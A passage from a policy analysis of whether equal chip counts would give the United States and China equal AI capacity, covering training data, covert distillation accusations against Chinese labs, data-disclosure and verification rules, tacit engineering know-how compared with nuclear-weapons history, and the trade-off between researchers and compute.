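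The Chinese government does not seem to think China has plenty of data, either. CSET's introduction to a translation of the National Data Administration's *Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (2026) says that the draft plan addresses data as a growing bottleneck for Chinese AI. The shortage is worst for robots and other systems that interact with the physical world. Whether data will hold back AI in general is disputed, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites work on both sides.

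Lee's argument is strongest for data that comes from using AI. According to Tang, China's daily token use rose from just over a trillion at the start of 2025 to 140 trillion in March 2026. More use exposes more of a model's mistakes, and a developer that keeps the logs can learn from them. A large home market therefore helps provide data from user interactions, and factories may help provide data for robots, but neither amounts to a general lead in data.

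### Distillation as a leak

*Distillation* means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. It can give a developer much of the benefit of proprietary data without access to any of it. Suppose a company pays mathematicians to write out solutions, trains a model on them and sells access to the model. Customers never see the solutions, but a rival can ask the model to solve new problems and train its own model on the answers. If the answers include the model's reasoning, the student learns how to work through problems as well as the results. The teacher can also grade the student's own attempts, which saves the rival some of the work of hiring experts and building environments.

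Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, acknowledges in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that leading developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. But it objects to rivals who distil its models covertly, on an industrial scale and without permission. It says that they acquire capabilities with a fraction of the time, computing power and money that independent development would take.

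If that is right, a chip count is a poor measure of what a state gains from distillation. The teacher model runs on its owner's chips, so American computing power produces the answers that a Chinese developer then uses as training data. The developer still needs its own chips to train on those answers, as Anthropic points out, but fewer than it otherwise would. Two states with equal hardware would therefore not be at parity if one could use the other's in this way.

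### The accusations of 2026 and the replies

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. The requests focused on coding, tool use and multi-step reasoning.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes much larger campaigns by seven Chinese companies. It attributes over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and over 23 million to Moonshot between May and July, and over 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July. Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*, puts the total at about 190 million exchanges. The increase since February could reflect more distillation, better detection or both.

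This traffic would barely add to a total measured in bytes. If an average exchange took up 100 kilobytes, all of Alibaba's exchanges would come to about 15 terabytes, less than a hundred-thousandth of the high-quality data in China's August inventory. The number of exchanges is not a good measure of value either. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours, presumably because answers from the older model were now worth less.

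Anthropic is an interested party because it competes with the companies it accuses and supports export controls on chips. It also holds the logs on which it bases the accusations. It says it identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses and account data, and in some cases from what industry partners saw on their own platforms. On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency made similar accusations in a joint advisory. AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation* quotes the advisory as saying the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". The advisory supports Anthropic's account, but less strongly than a fully independent inquiry would, because OpenAI and Anthropic strongly championed the investigation, according to Caixin Global (2026).

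China's Ministry of Commerce called the agencies' accusations baseless the next day. In the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026), a spokesperson describes distillation as a neutral method that developers everywhere use. The spokesperson adds that American companies extensively distil Chinese models, and that some of them impose unfair geographical restrictions on users. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu (which trades abroad as Z.ai) did not immediately answer AP's request for comment.

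The ministry's reply is more about whether distillation is wrong than whether it happened. Distilling a model that its developer has released for anyone to use is different from using fraudulent accounts to distil one whose terms forbid distillation. But the line is not always clear, and Fortune (2026) questioned where industry standard practice begins. American companies also disagree among themselves. According to Caixin Global, the chip maker Nvidia published a letter in July, which Meta and Microsoft also signed, urging policymakers not to confuse legitimate distillation with unauthorised extraction.

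How much the Chinese models gained matters most for parity. Anthropic says that the rapid progress of these companies depends "in significant part" on American models. In its own experiments, distillation brought large gains from fewer exchanges than the companies collected. That makes the claim plausible, but it does not measure how much any Chinese model gained from Claude. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, drew a stronger conclusion: "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us." He would be right about a company that only copied, but one that also does its own research could use distillation to catch up and then get ahead.

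### The reported Chinese inquiry

Distillation can also send data to the teacher model's owner, who receives the questions put to it. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi passed their customers' conversations to Claude and trained on its replies. One Moonshot customer, whom Anthropic assesses as probably linked to the Chinese military, was analysing footage from hundreds of surveillance cameras in Chengdu. Requests that DeepSeek passed on exposed working passwords for a Russian government database.

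China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, then opened an inquiry, according to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*, which relies on unnamed people with knowledge of the matter. The Standard's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI face Beijing's probe over potential data leaks* (2026), citing that report, says officials visited DeepSeek and Moonshot to interview executives and staff. The officials reportedly feared that sensitive military, police and company information had reached the United States. Stan adds that the regulator summoned all seven companies but soon focused on DeepSeek and Moonshot. As of 22 September, it had not decided on any penalty, neither company had commented publicly, and Stan's outlet had not verified the report.

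The inquiry concerns user data that may have left China, so it does not show that Beijing accepts the accusation of copying. However, a finding that the companies had sent customers' conversations to Claude would support part of Anthropic's account. It would also give the two governments a common interest in stopping that traffic, since Washington wants to prevent the capabilities of American models from going abroad and Beijing wants to keep its citizens' and soldiers' data in China.

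### Declaring data

Two laws already require developers to describe their training data, though neither concerns parity. The European Union's AI Act obliges companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of the content they trained on. The European Commission's template for the summary, issued in July 2025, has headings that include public datasets, private datasets, content taken from websites, user data and synthetic (machine-generated) data. The duty applies wherever a company is based, so American and Chinese developers that sell models in Europe must complete the same form.

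California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post an overview of their datasets. They must state the sources or owners of the datasets, roughly how many data points they contain, whether the developer bought or licensed any of the data, and whether it used synthetic data.

A treaty could borrow this format, but it would inherit some weaknesses. The EU template records the size of training data in broad bands, and the top band for text is anything above 10 trillion tokens, so a developer with 15 trillion tokens would tick the same box as one with 100 trillion. The template has no separate category for expert-written examples or training environments, although these may account for much of the difference between developers' models. AB 2013 exempts systems that developers build for national security and supply only to the federal government, which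 are the ones a rival would most want to know about.

Longer forms would reveal more, but a full description of a developer's data would help competitors reproduce it. States would probably agree only to general descriptions, or to detailed ones that inspectors keep confidential. Even a general declaration could help reveal distillation. The EU template asks developers to identify models they used to generate synthetic data. A company that had secretly distilled a rival's model would have to admit it or make a false statement, which its employees could expose.

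### Limiting data

The US Department of Justice has found a unit for limiting the movement of data: the number of people the data describes. Its rule on bulk sensitive data, in force since April 2025, prohibits or restricts transactions that would give China and five other countries access to personal data about Americans above certain amounts. The thresholds are more than:

- 100 people for human genomes;
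- 1,000 people for fingerprints and other biometric identifiers;
- 1,000 devices for precise locations;
- 10,000 people for health or financial records;
- 100,000 people for identifiers such as account names linked to other personal details.

The thresholds are low where a single record can do the most harm. They apply even if the seller has removed names or encrypted the data.

Counting people works here because the rule is meant to protect them from spying and blackmail, and the danger rises roughly with the number exposed. AI capacity does not rise with that number in the same way, since a training environment for software engineering or a mathematician's proof can add to it without describing anybody. The rule also restricts transfers between countries without capping what either may hold. Two states could therefore adopt matching rules and keep their citizens' data from each other without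 narrowing the gap between their stocks.

The United States and China could also agree to ban covert distillation. Unusually for arms control, the injured party could look for violations in its own records, without sending inspectors abroad. Proving a violation to others would be harder, because the traffic comes through intermediaries and a company that published all its evidence would help the next offender avoid detection. If Anthropic is right, a ban would mostly protect the American lead, so China would presumably want something in return, such as more chips or legal access to American models. Negotiators would also need to define distillation. A Chinese compliance specialist told Caixin that neither country's law defines it clearly.

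### Verifying training data

Limits on training data are harder to verify than limits on transfers, because a finished model does not come with a list of its training data. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) considers how inspectors might find out what a model was trained on. The paper aims to halt dangerous AI development rather than keep rivals level, but a parity agreement with rules on data would need the same tools.

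He points to methods that Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed in 2023 for proving which data a developer used. The developer keeps a record of the training data in the order the model processed it, along with the code and copies of the model saved at intervals. To limit the computation needed, inspectors choose only some of the intervals, repeat the training from one saved copy to the next, and check that they arrive at nearly the same model. They can also test the saved copies on the listed documents, because models tend to do unusually well on text they have just processed. If a copy does no better than usual on a document listed shortly before it was saved, the record may be false.

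Scher says that these methods need more research before inspectors can rely on them. They also require access to data that companies guard closely, and they show what data went into a particular model but not what other data its developer has stored. They cannot detect a training run on chips that inspectors do not know about, so checks on data would depend on a reliable count of hardware.

Once inspectors know what the data is, they still need a rule to apply to it. As an illustration, Scher suggests that an agreement might cap coding tokens at 5% of a model's training data, to prevent models from becoming good enough at programming to do AI research themselves. Software can separate code from other text reasonably well, so inspectors could calculate the share.

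A developer could evade a limit on the share of one kind of training data by adding other material. If code were limited to 5%, for example, a developer could increase its code from 750 billion tokens to a trillion by expanding the training set from 15 trillion tokens to 20 trillion with text it did not care about. But for a model of a given size, training takes computing power in proportion to the number of tokens, so under a ceiling on operations, padding would use up part of the developer's allowance. Scher would add a second test, that the finished model score below some threshold on AI research tasks, though he notes that nobody can yet establish an upper bound on what a model can do.

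The 5% rule would also miss improvements in the code, since a developer could replace mediocre programs with excellent ones and keep the share constant. Scher acknowledges that a *data improvement* may be hard to define in an agreement. The term would have to cover removing errors, writing harder problems and correcting a flawed scoring program, none of which necessarily adds a byte. He suggests restricting things that are easier to identify: how much of the data an AI system generated, which models developers may use to generate it, or which subjects it covers. Inspectors could test for machine-generated text with detection software, but a ban on such text would not stop a state from hiring more experts to write examples.

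## Engineering know-how that is hard to write down

Some of what an AI company knows exists only in the habits and judgement of its engineers, so a rival that obtained its chips, data and code could still struggle to train a comparable model. People acquire this *tacit know-how* through practice and contact with those who have it, and they cannot fully write it down. Inspectors could not photograph or copy it. Most evidence of how much it matters comes from older technologies, above all nuclear weapons, and AI resembles them only partly.

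### Tacit know-how, secrets and published methods

Michael Polanyi, an émigré chemist in mid-twentieth-century Britain, summed up the idea as "we can know more than we can tell". Dennis explains in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal, that Polanyi had a political aim. Polanyi feared that governments would take control of science, as he thought Nazi Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union had, and argued that no state could possess such personal knowledge. A parity agreement that covered know-how would still require states to account for it.

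In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied how such knowledge spreads by following British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of gas laser. He found that none succeeded using published papers alone. Those that succeeded had been in touch with people who already had a working laser. In *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie (1996) concludes from work like this that competence spreads more slowly than papers do, because it passes from person to person, and that it can die out if nobody practises it.

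An engineer can learn a published method, such as the design of the Transformer, by reading the paper. An *algorithmic secret* is a method that its owner could write down but withholds, so one leaked document is enough to transfer it. Tacit know-how is hard to write down, so a rival has to hire people who have it or spend time on trial and error.

The boundary between tacit and explicit knowledge shifts. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes a definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". That covers things nobody has bothered to write down as well as things nobody could. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a technique for copying DNA. At first, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Manufacturers later built that skill into a machine that laboratories now buy.

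### What a large training run demands

A developer trains its largest models on thousands of chips for weeks or months. It cannot afford a full-size trial run, so its engineers have to make expensive decisions on incomplete evidence.

One such decision is what to do when training becomes unstable. Engineers watch the *loss*, a measure of the model's errors, which should fall steadily but sometimes jumps. When Google trained its PaLM model, announced in 2022, the loss jumped about 20 times. The engineers returned to a copy of the model saved about 100 steps before each jump and skipped the next 200 to 500 batches of data. The same batches caused no jump when training resumed from a different saved copy, so bad data alone could not have been the cause. Google published this remedy, but an engineer who sees a jump in another run still has to judge whether to skip data, slow the training, look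 for a faulty chip or wait.

Engineers also have to decide which ideas to use in the large training run. They test ideas on small models, but some improvements shrink or vanish when the model is a thousand times bigger. Formulas fitted to small runs can forecast the overall loss fairly well, but they are less useful for predicting whether a particular change will still help in the large run. Someone who has seen many changes fail will probably guess better than a newcomer, partly because companies rarely publish their failures.

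Keeping a large training run going despite hardware failures takes practice. While training the largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 chips, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. It reported that the system still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. A less practised team that managed 45% would get about half as much training from the same hardware, even though the two teams would be equal by chip count.

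Companies have turned part of this work into software that detects a failed machine and restarts the run, so it is hard to say how much of the remaining skill is tacit. The best-documented attempt to answer a similar question about a technology of national importance concerns the atomic bomb.

### The argument that nuclear weapons could be uninvented

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) disputes the common claim that the bomb cannot be uninvented because the knowledge of how to make it will always exist. It accepts that the physics in textbooks would survive, but argues that if building a bomb also takes tacit know-how, and designers stopped passing it on, that know-how would be lost after perhaps two generations. A later state could still build a bomb, but it would have to reinvent much of the work rather than copy it from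 old documents.

Their first evidence is that the physicists of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, badly underestimated the job. Robert Oppenheimer, who would direct the laboratory at Los Alamos, thought in 1942 that three experienced people and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory included 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, it had about 3,000 technical staff. Part of this growth came from a gap in written knowledge, since plutonium from reactors behaved differently from the tiny samples studied earlier. Much of the rest came from practical problems, such as casting explosives without cracks or bubbles.

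MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly 50 current and former staff of American weapons laboratories. By then designers had computer programs of up to a million lines that simulated explosions, but insisted these could not replace judgement. One said that the programs accounted for 95% of the physical phenomena at best, and sometimes only 50%. Designers considered a prediction "pretty good" if the measured energy of a test came within 25% of it. New designers took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully, and one interviewee estimated that the country had about 50 good designers in the late 1980s. One designer had tried to write all this knowledge down in a classified textbook and given up.

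Factory workers needed judgement too. To bond metal parts for one warhead, they had to remove all the oxide from a surface, and a person watching the surface turn shiny and then slightly hazy could judge the right moment better than any instrument.

The history of later weapons programmes provides the third kind of evidence. MacKenzie and Spinardi compiled these dates:

| Country | Work began | First test | Contact with earlier designers | Tried to copy an earlier bomb |
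|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | No | No |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | No | No |

Soviet designers had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for them. They still had to repeat the calculations and experiments, and they took slightly longer than the Americans had. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, asked for 70 people but needed many times that number. According to American officials, Pakistan later received a complete design from China but still took several years to master the implosion system, which uses explosives to squeeze the core.

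Documents were not always enough even inside one country. When the United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952, its cleared staff could read everything Los Alamos had written. Livermore's first two tests still failed, and one explosion was too weak to bring down the tower that held the device. These failures are weaker evidence of the limits of documents than they seem, because Livermore had chosen an untried material for the core instead of copying Los Alamos.

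Iraq tried to make up for its lack of nuclear weapons know-how through purchases. By 1991 it had collected the relevant literature and computer programs, along with furnaces, presses and high-speed cameras from Western companies. International inspectors found at least five bomb designs, each better than the last, but none was ready to build. MacKenzie and Spinardi cite the judgement that Iraq's main weakness was a lack of skilled people. An Israeli air raid in 1981 had also disabled the reactor that may have been its intended source of plutonium.

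### How far the argument holds

The dates in the table are weaker evidence than they look, because every country listed had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, and nobody knows how long the design alone would have taken. Britain and France both took five years, although only Britain had veterans of Los Alamos. MacKenzie and Spinardi attribute part of the British delay to scarce resources and to government departments that would not release skilled staff, and they decline to estimate how long a design takes.

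They acknowledge other difficulties. When they wrote, every later nuclear state seemed to have succeeded with its first test, which would be surprising if the necessary skill were largely confined to the places where it developed. North Korea has since broken that pattern. Its first test, in 2006, produced a much smaller explosion than reportedly planned. The designers they interviewed worked on sophisticated weapons with small margins for error, and some wanted to prevent a ban on testing, which gave them a reason to stress the importance of their experience. Three of the four countries that followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs did so faster than the United States had, so tacit know-how may matter most at the start of a weapons program.

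A state that develops nuclear weapons later also has the advantage of knowing that they can be built, which secrecy cannot remove. Its engineers can learn much of the skill needed to handle and machine plutonium, and to predict how neutrons behave in it, by working in civilian nuclear power.

The Nth Country Experiment is another reason for caution. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* recounts how the Livermore laboratory asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources. They succeeded, but only on paper, and most of the know-how MacKenzie and Spinardi describe concerns turning a design into a physical device. In their 1995 newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that people prepared to take short cuts might put together a crude device reasonably quickly.

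Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit know-how will probably not stop a weapons programme, but will make it fail more often early on, cost more and take longer. That seems about right. It means that tacit know-how mainly affects how long a programme takes, which is also what a rival in AI would want to know.

The United States has since provided a partial test of the argument, because it stopped explosive testing in 1992. Gusterson (2005) describes laboratories trying to train new scientists on simulations and to interpret old test data "long buried in dusty filing cabinets". Even a change of glue in an ageing weapon could alarm a design team. Sims and Henke, in *Repairing Credibility* (2012), study how the laboratories and their political sponsors rebuilt confidence in the weapons by organising expertise around simulation and experiments short of a nuclear explosion. On this view, know-how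 can change form as well as die out, and an institution with money and a purpose can slow the loss. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a system of materials, skills and institutions.

### What this implies for a count

If two states have the same documents and equipment, the one with a practised team has more capacity. A count of papers, code and machines understates what an experienced state can do and overstates what a state can do if it has bought these things but never used them. In 1953, Los Alamos and Livermore would have scored alike on written knowledge, but only Los Alamos could reliably build a bomb.

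Skill also changes while the recorded quantities stay the same. A laboratory that stops training large models keeps its files and most of its chips, but its engineers leave or get out of practice. A declaration that was accurate when made would therefore go out of date even if no one broke a rule. The loss would vary between states. One that kept training medium-sized models for civilian use would retain much of the skill that the largest runs require, just as a country with nuclear power stations retains some of the skills needed to build a bomb. Bans on nuclear tests restrict learning in the same way, because designers lose the practice that trains their judgement.

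AI engineers, like nuclear bomb designers, rely on approximate predictions, can run few full-scale trials and learn from senior colleagues. But AI engineers have far more chances to practise. They can run small experiments every day, whereas nuclear tests were rare, expensive and politically sensitive, and destroyed most of the instruments placed near them. An AI experiment also leaves a complete digital record and a model that can be run again. Much of the software is public, and copying a trained model's weights, the numbers it learned, also copies whatever know-how went into them. These differences suggest that a new AI team could catch up faster than a new bomb team, though they don't show how much faster.

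### Measuring know-how by what compute leaves unexplained

One way to look for know-how is to subtract the effect of compute from models' performance and see whether some companies' models still do better than others'. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) does this for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It measures performance by score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and calculates training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Most of the data comes from a public leaderboard for open models. For 16 proprietary models, the paper uses an outside website's estimates of model size and training data.

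They then fitted this equation:

log-odds of score = constant + b × log(compute) + period effect + company effect + residual

The log-odds of a score *y* are ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)). The period effect captures progress that all developers share, and the company effect captures any lasting advantage of one developer. The residual is what remains for the individual model. The estimate of b was 0.79, so ten times as much compute would raise a score of 50% to about 69%.

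Across all 809 models, differences in compute explained 32% of the variation in performance, and company effects explained about 14%. Another 47% was specific to individual models. Mertens and colleagues put the company share at 14–18% in their main summary, but it reached 34% in one of their smaller samples.

At the frontier, compute mattered much more. Mertens and colleagues compared the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which by their figures used roughly 5,000 times as much training compute. They attribute 77% of the first model's performance and 88% of the second's to compute, and summarise the share as 80–90%. The log-odds of the top score rose by 2.5. Greater compute alone would have added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the difference between the two companies 0.3. GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's standards, which reduced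 the gain by 1.3.

GPT-4.5's compute is one of the 16 outside estimates, but scaling still accounted for most of the growth at the frontier when Mertens and colleagues dropped all of them. This result indicates that leading models got better mainly because developers used vastly more compute on them. It is less informative about hardware parity, because if an agreement made compute equal, efficiency would have to explain any gap between the two sides.

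A company effect can also be expressed as a multiple of compute, by the formula 10^(company effect / b). Microsoft's effect of 1.407, for example, means that a typical small developer would need about 60 times as much compute to match its models. Applying the formula to the other published coefficients gives this ranking:

| Developer | Home country | Efficiency relative to small developers | Clearly different from small developers? |
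|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | United States | 61 times | Yes |
| Microsoft | United States | 60.5 times | Yes |
| 01.AI | China | 23 times | Yes |
| xAI | United States | 13 times | No |
| OpenAI | United States | 10 times | No |
| Anthropic | United States | 9 times | No |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | China | 7 times | Yes |
| Google | United States | 6 times | Yes |
| Meta | United States | 5 times | Weakly |
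| DeepSeek | China | 2.3 times | No |

The gap of up to 61 times is therefore between Nvidia and a group of small developers, many of which are not companies. The gap between Nvidia and DeepSeek is about 27 times. Neither country has a consistent lead, and the estimates are least certain for several of the developers that matter most to the balance between the two. DeepSeek's last place is also odd, given its reputation for efficient engineering.

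The ranking probably reflects data and distillation more than tacit know-how. Mertens and colleagues define the "secret sauce" broadly enough to include good datasets, teacher models and skilled engineering, and their regression cannot separate the effects of these. For example, Nvidia made Minitron 4B, the smallest model from a major developer to pass one of the study's performance thresholds, by cutting down a larger model and then training what remained by distillation. The compute that Mertens and colleagues record for it matches the distillation stage alone, so the figure appears to omit the compute used to train the larger model, which would make Minitron look more efficient than it was.

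Efficiency also varies greatly within companies. After allowing for developer and release date, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as models at the 10th. On a mathematics test, the ratio was 186. Some of this must reflect specialisation, since a company may train one model for mathematics and another for conversation. But if one company's models differ this much, their average efficiency is a poor guide to what its engineers could do next.

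Economists face the same problem when they estimate a country's productivity as the residual, the growth that labour and capital do not explain. The residual is real, but it combines skill, luck, unmeasured inputs and errors in the data. In AI, the estimate also comes late, because an analyst needs a finished model and figures for its size and training data, which leading developers now often withhold. The study leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because it had no data on how much compute they use to do so. Negotiators could use a residual to argue that one side had been more efficient in the past, but not to tell how efficient that side is today.

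### How quickly rivals imitate

Recent experience mostly suggests that tacit know-how is not a high barrier in AI. If it were, rivals would need a long time to reproduce each other's advances, or would have to hire the people who made them. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 without publishing its training method. DeepSeek released R1, with comparable scores, four months later, in January 2025.

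The gap between release dates is a rough measure, because DeepSeek may have begun before o1 appeared and OpenAI had certainly been working on o1 before releasing it. OpenAI also said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. Even so, DeepSeek, a Chinese company with mostly Chinese-trained staff, did not need OpenAI's documents or, as far as anyone has shown, its engineers. Knowing that the approach worked presumably helped DeepSeek, just as knowing that an atomic bomb worked helped the Soviet Union.

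Imitation has sometimes taken longer. OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper in May 2020, and two years later Meta released OPT, an open model of the same size meant to roughly match it. Meta might have finished sooner if it had started earlier. Its engineers also published the logbook of OPT's training run, which records dozens of restarts after hardware failures. Engineers had previously passed on this kind of experience by word of mouth, and each document like the logbook makes the work easier for the next team.

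Mertens and colleagues conclude that methods may spread more slowly than people often assume, because part of the efficiency gain stays with particular companies. Their evidence is compatible with others copying the main ideas quickly and the details more slowly.

Elsewhere, transferring know-how has required people to move. Dennis describes how physicists in the 1930s struggled to build cyclotrons, early particle accelerators, even though the Berkeley group that invented them had published many papers. When Merle Tuve, one of the best experimenters of the time, decided to build one in Washington, he hired a Berkeley graduate to make sure it would work. Dennis also cites reports that Iran brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist to teach it how to make fast detonators. Both cases involve physical apparatus, which suggests that, within AI, making chips should depend more on experienced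 people than writing training code does.

### The former ASML engineers in Shenzhen

Only ASML makes lithography machines that print circuits on silicon with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Since 2018 the United States has pressed the Netherlands to keep them out of China. In December 2025, Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* reported that a secret project in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. Two unnamed people with knowledge of the project said the team included former ASML engineers, who had reverse-engineered the company's machines.

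According to the report carried in TechCentral's *China races to crack EUV lithography as chip war with the West*, China's prototype EUV machine dates from early 2025 and fills almost an entire factory floor. It generated EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Months earlier, ASML's chief executive had said that China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology.

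Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025) reports that the project's engineers worked under false names, so its managers evidently thought them valuable enough to hide. But Jacobs, in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, says that the team also relied on parts from older ASML machines, some of them bought second-hand, and that the mirrors remained a serious problem. The German firm Zeiss makes the mirrors for ASML and needs months to produce and align them. A Chinese institute had passed EUV light through its own optical system, but its precision was still well behind.

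Sceptics thought the news of a Chinese EUV prototype was exaggerated. Jacobs, in *The myth of China's stolen EUV machine meets reality*, calls the prototype a patchwork of scavenged components and points out that the know-how behind ASML's machines is spread across thousands of suppliers in the United States, Europe and Japan. Hiring people from ASML would give China only part of it. Tacit know-how of this kind is held by a group rather than by any one person. The British team had a similar problem after the Second World War, when more than 20 veterans of Los Alamos found that none of them knew how to make a crucible for molten plutonium.

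The Tribune's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims* reports that the Shenzhen machine had still not produced a working chip by October 2026, and that South Korean specialists doubt China can develop a viable EUV machine within a decade. One of them suspects that China's EUV claims are partly meant to persuade Washington that its export controls are futile.

That month a Chinese start-up, Langdao Silex, displayed an EUV light source that it says produces more than 15 watts. Commercial machines need roughly 500. According to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*, the company did not switch the device on, and it seems to measure the light at the source, whereas ASML measures what is left after mirrors have collected it. The claimed output is similar to that of Western sources from 2007 to 2012.

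Langdao Silex's founders came from a laboratory at Tsinghua University, not from ASML. If their claims are true, a team trained in China can also produce EUV light, and the former ASML engineers may have sped up that step without being indispensable to it. Nobody has shown that either group can combine the light, the mirrors and the control software into a machine that runs reliably for months. ASML and its partners Cymer and Trumpf spent more than 20 years developing just the light source.

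Export controls deny China both Zeiss's mirrors and the experience of working with them, so it is impossible to separate the effects of skill and equipment in this case. But the case does show how counting hardware could mislead negotiators about the future. The Shenzhen machine adds nothing to China's total until it makes its first chip, however much China's engineers have learned from building it.

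## Whether equal hardware gives equal capacity

Whether two states with equal hardware have equal AI capacity depends partly on whether researchers can make up for a lack of chips. A good researcher may design an experiment that needs a tenth of the computing power, or recognize that the experiment is not worth running. But if ideas can be tested only in large experiments, a state with no spare chips gains little by hiring more researchers. Economists call two inputs *substitutes* if more of one readily makes up for less of the other, and *complements* if each is of little use without the other.

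### A formula for trading people against chips

The *elasticity of substitution*, written here as s, is a number for how easily one input replaces another. Zero means not at all, and higher values mean more easily. Let L be research labour, K the compute available for research, and R the research they produce together:

R = (0.5L^r + 0.5K^r)^(1/r), where r = (s − 1)/s

The formula weights labour and compute equally only for convenience. At s = 1 it becomes the square root of L × K, and as s approaches zero it approaches the smaller of L and K. Suppose a state starts with L = K = 1, so R = 1. The table shows its output if it hires more researchers without getting more chips, and the labour it would need to keep R at 1 if it lost half its chips.

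| Elasticity s | R with twice the labour | R with ten times the labour | Labour needed to offset losing half the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.47 | 4.6 | 1.6 times as much |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | Twice as much |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | No amount is enough |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | No amount is enough |

When s is below 1, a cap on compute also caps what talent can add. At s = 0.5, for example, R never reaches 2 however many people the state hires. When s is above 1, enough talent can offset any shortage of chips.

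When the difference in talent is modest, the exact elasticity has little effect on the research lead. American institutions employed about 1.5 times as many top researchers as Chinese ones in 2022. With equal compute, and L and K in balance on the Chinese side, the formula converts this ratio into an American research lead of 24% at s = 2.58 and 20% at s = 0.5. Only an elasticity close to zero would eliminate the lead.

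The elasticity (s) matters far more if negotiators want to compensate the side with fewer researchers by giving it extra chips. The formula treats researchers (L) and compute (K) alike, so a state that had lost half its researchers would need 1.6 times as much compute to make up for them at s = 2.58, while at s = 0.5 no number of chips would be enough.

Equal hardware does not even guarantee equal K, because a state also uses chips to train its final models and serve customers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that "compute" most often refers to training, but sometimes to experiments, which could strongly complement research labour. If one state devoted 60% of its chips to research and its rival 30%, the first would have twice the research compute under the same cap, and an inspector who only counted chips would not notice the difference.

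### What four companies' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They assume that a company wants to do its research as cheaply as possible, so it uses more of whichever input has become relatively cheaper. The better the two inputs replace each other, the further it will shift:

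ln(K/L) = constant + s × ln(wage/price of compute)

If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company's research compute per employee should rise by about s%, where s is the elasticity of substitution between people and compute. Whitfill and Wu fitted this relationship to 27 annual observations between 2014 and 2024 and estimated s at 2.58, which would make people and compute strong substitutes.

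They then measured the compute input another way, by counting how many experiments near the size of the current frontier model a company could run with its research compute. Frontier models grow every year, and an experiment large enough to be informative in 2020 may be too small to reveal much about a model in 2024. A company whose research compute and largest model both grow tenfold can run no more of these near-frontier experiments than before. With this measure, they estimated an elasticity of −0.10. The elasticity cannot be negative in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that researchers cannot replace frontier experiments at all.

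The estimates conflict because one operation on a chip became much cheaper relative to a researcher's wage, while one frontier experiment became more expensive. Over the same period, companies shifted their spending from wages to compute. If the input is measured in operations, companies bought more compute as it became cheaper, as they would if it were a good substitute for researchers. If the input is measured in frontier experiments, companies kept paying for compute as its price rose, because researchers could not replace it.

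Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two models. They have somewhat better data for the model based on operations. But allowing for the size of the largest training runs completely changed that model's result, which should not have happened if the model were right.

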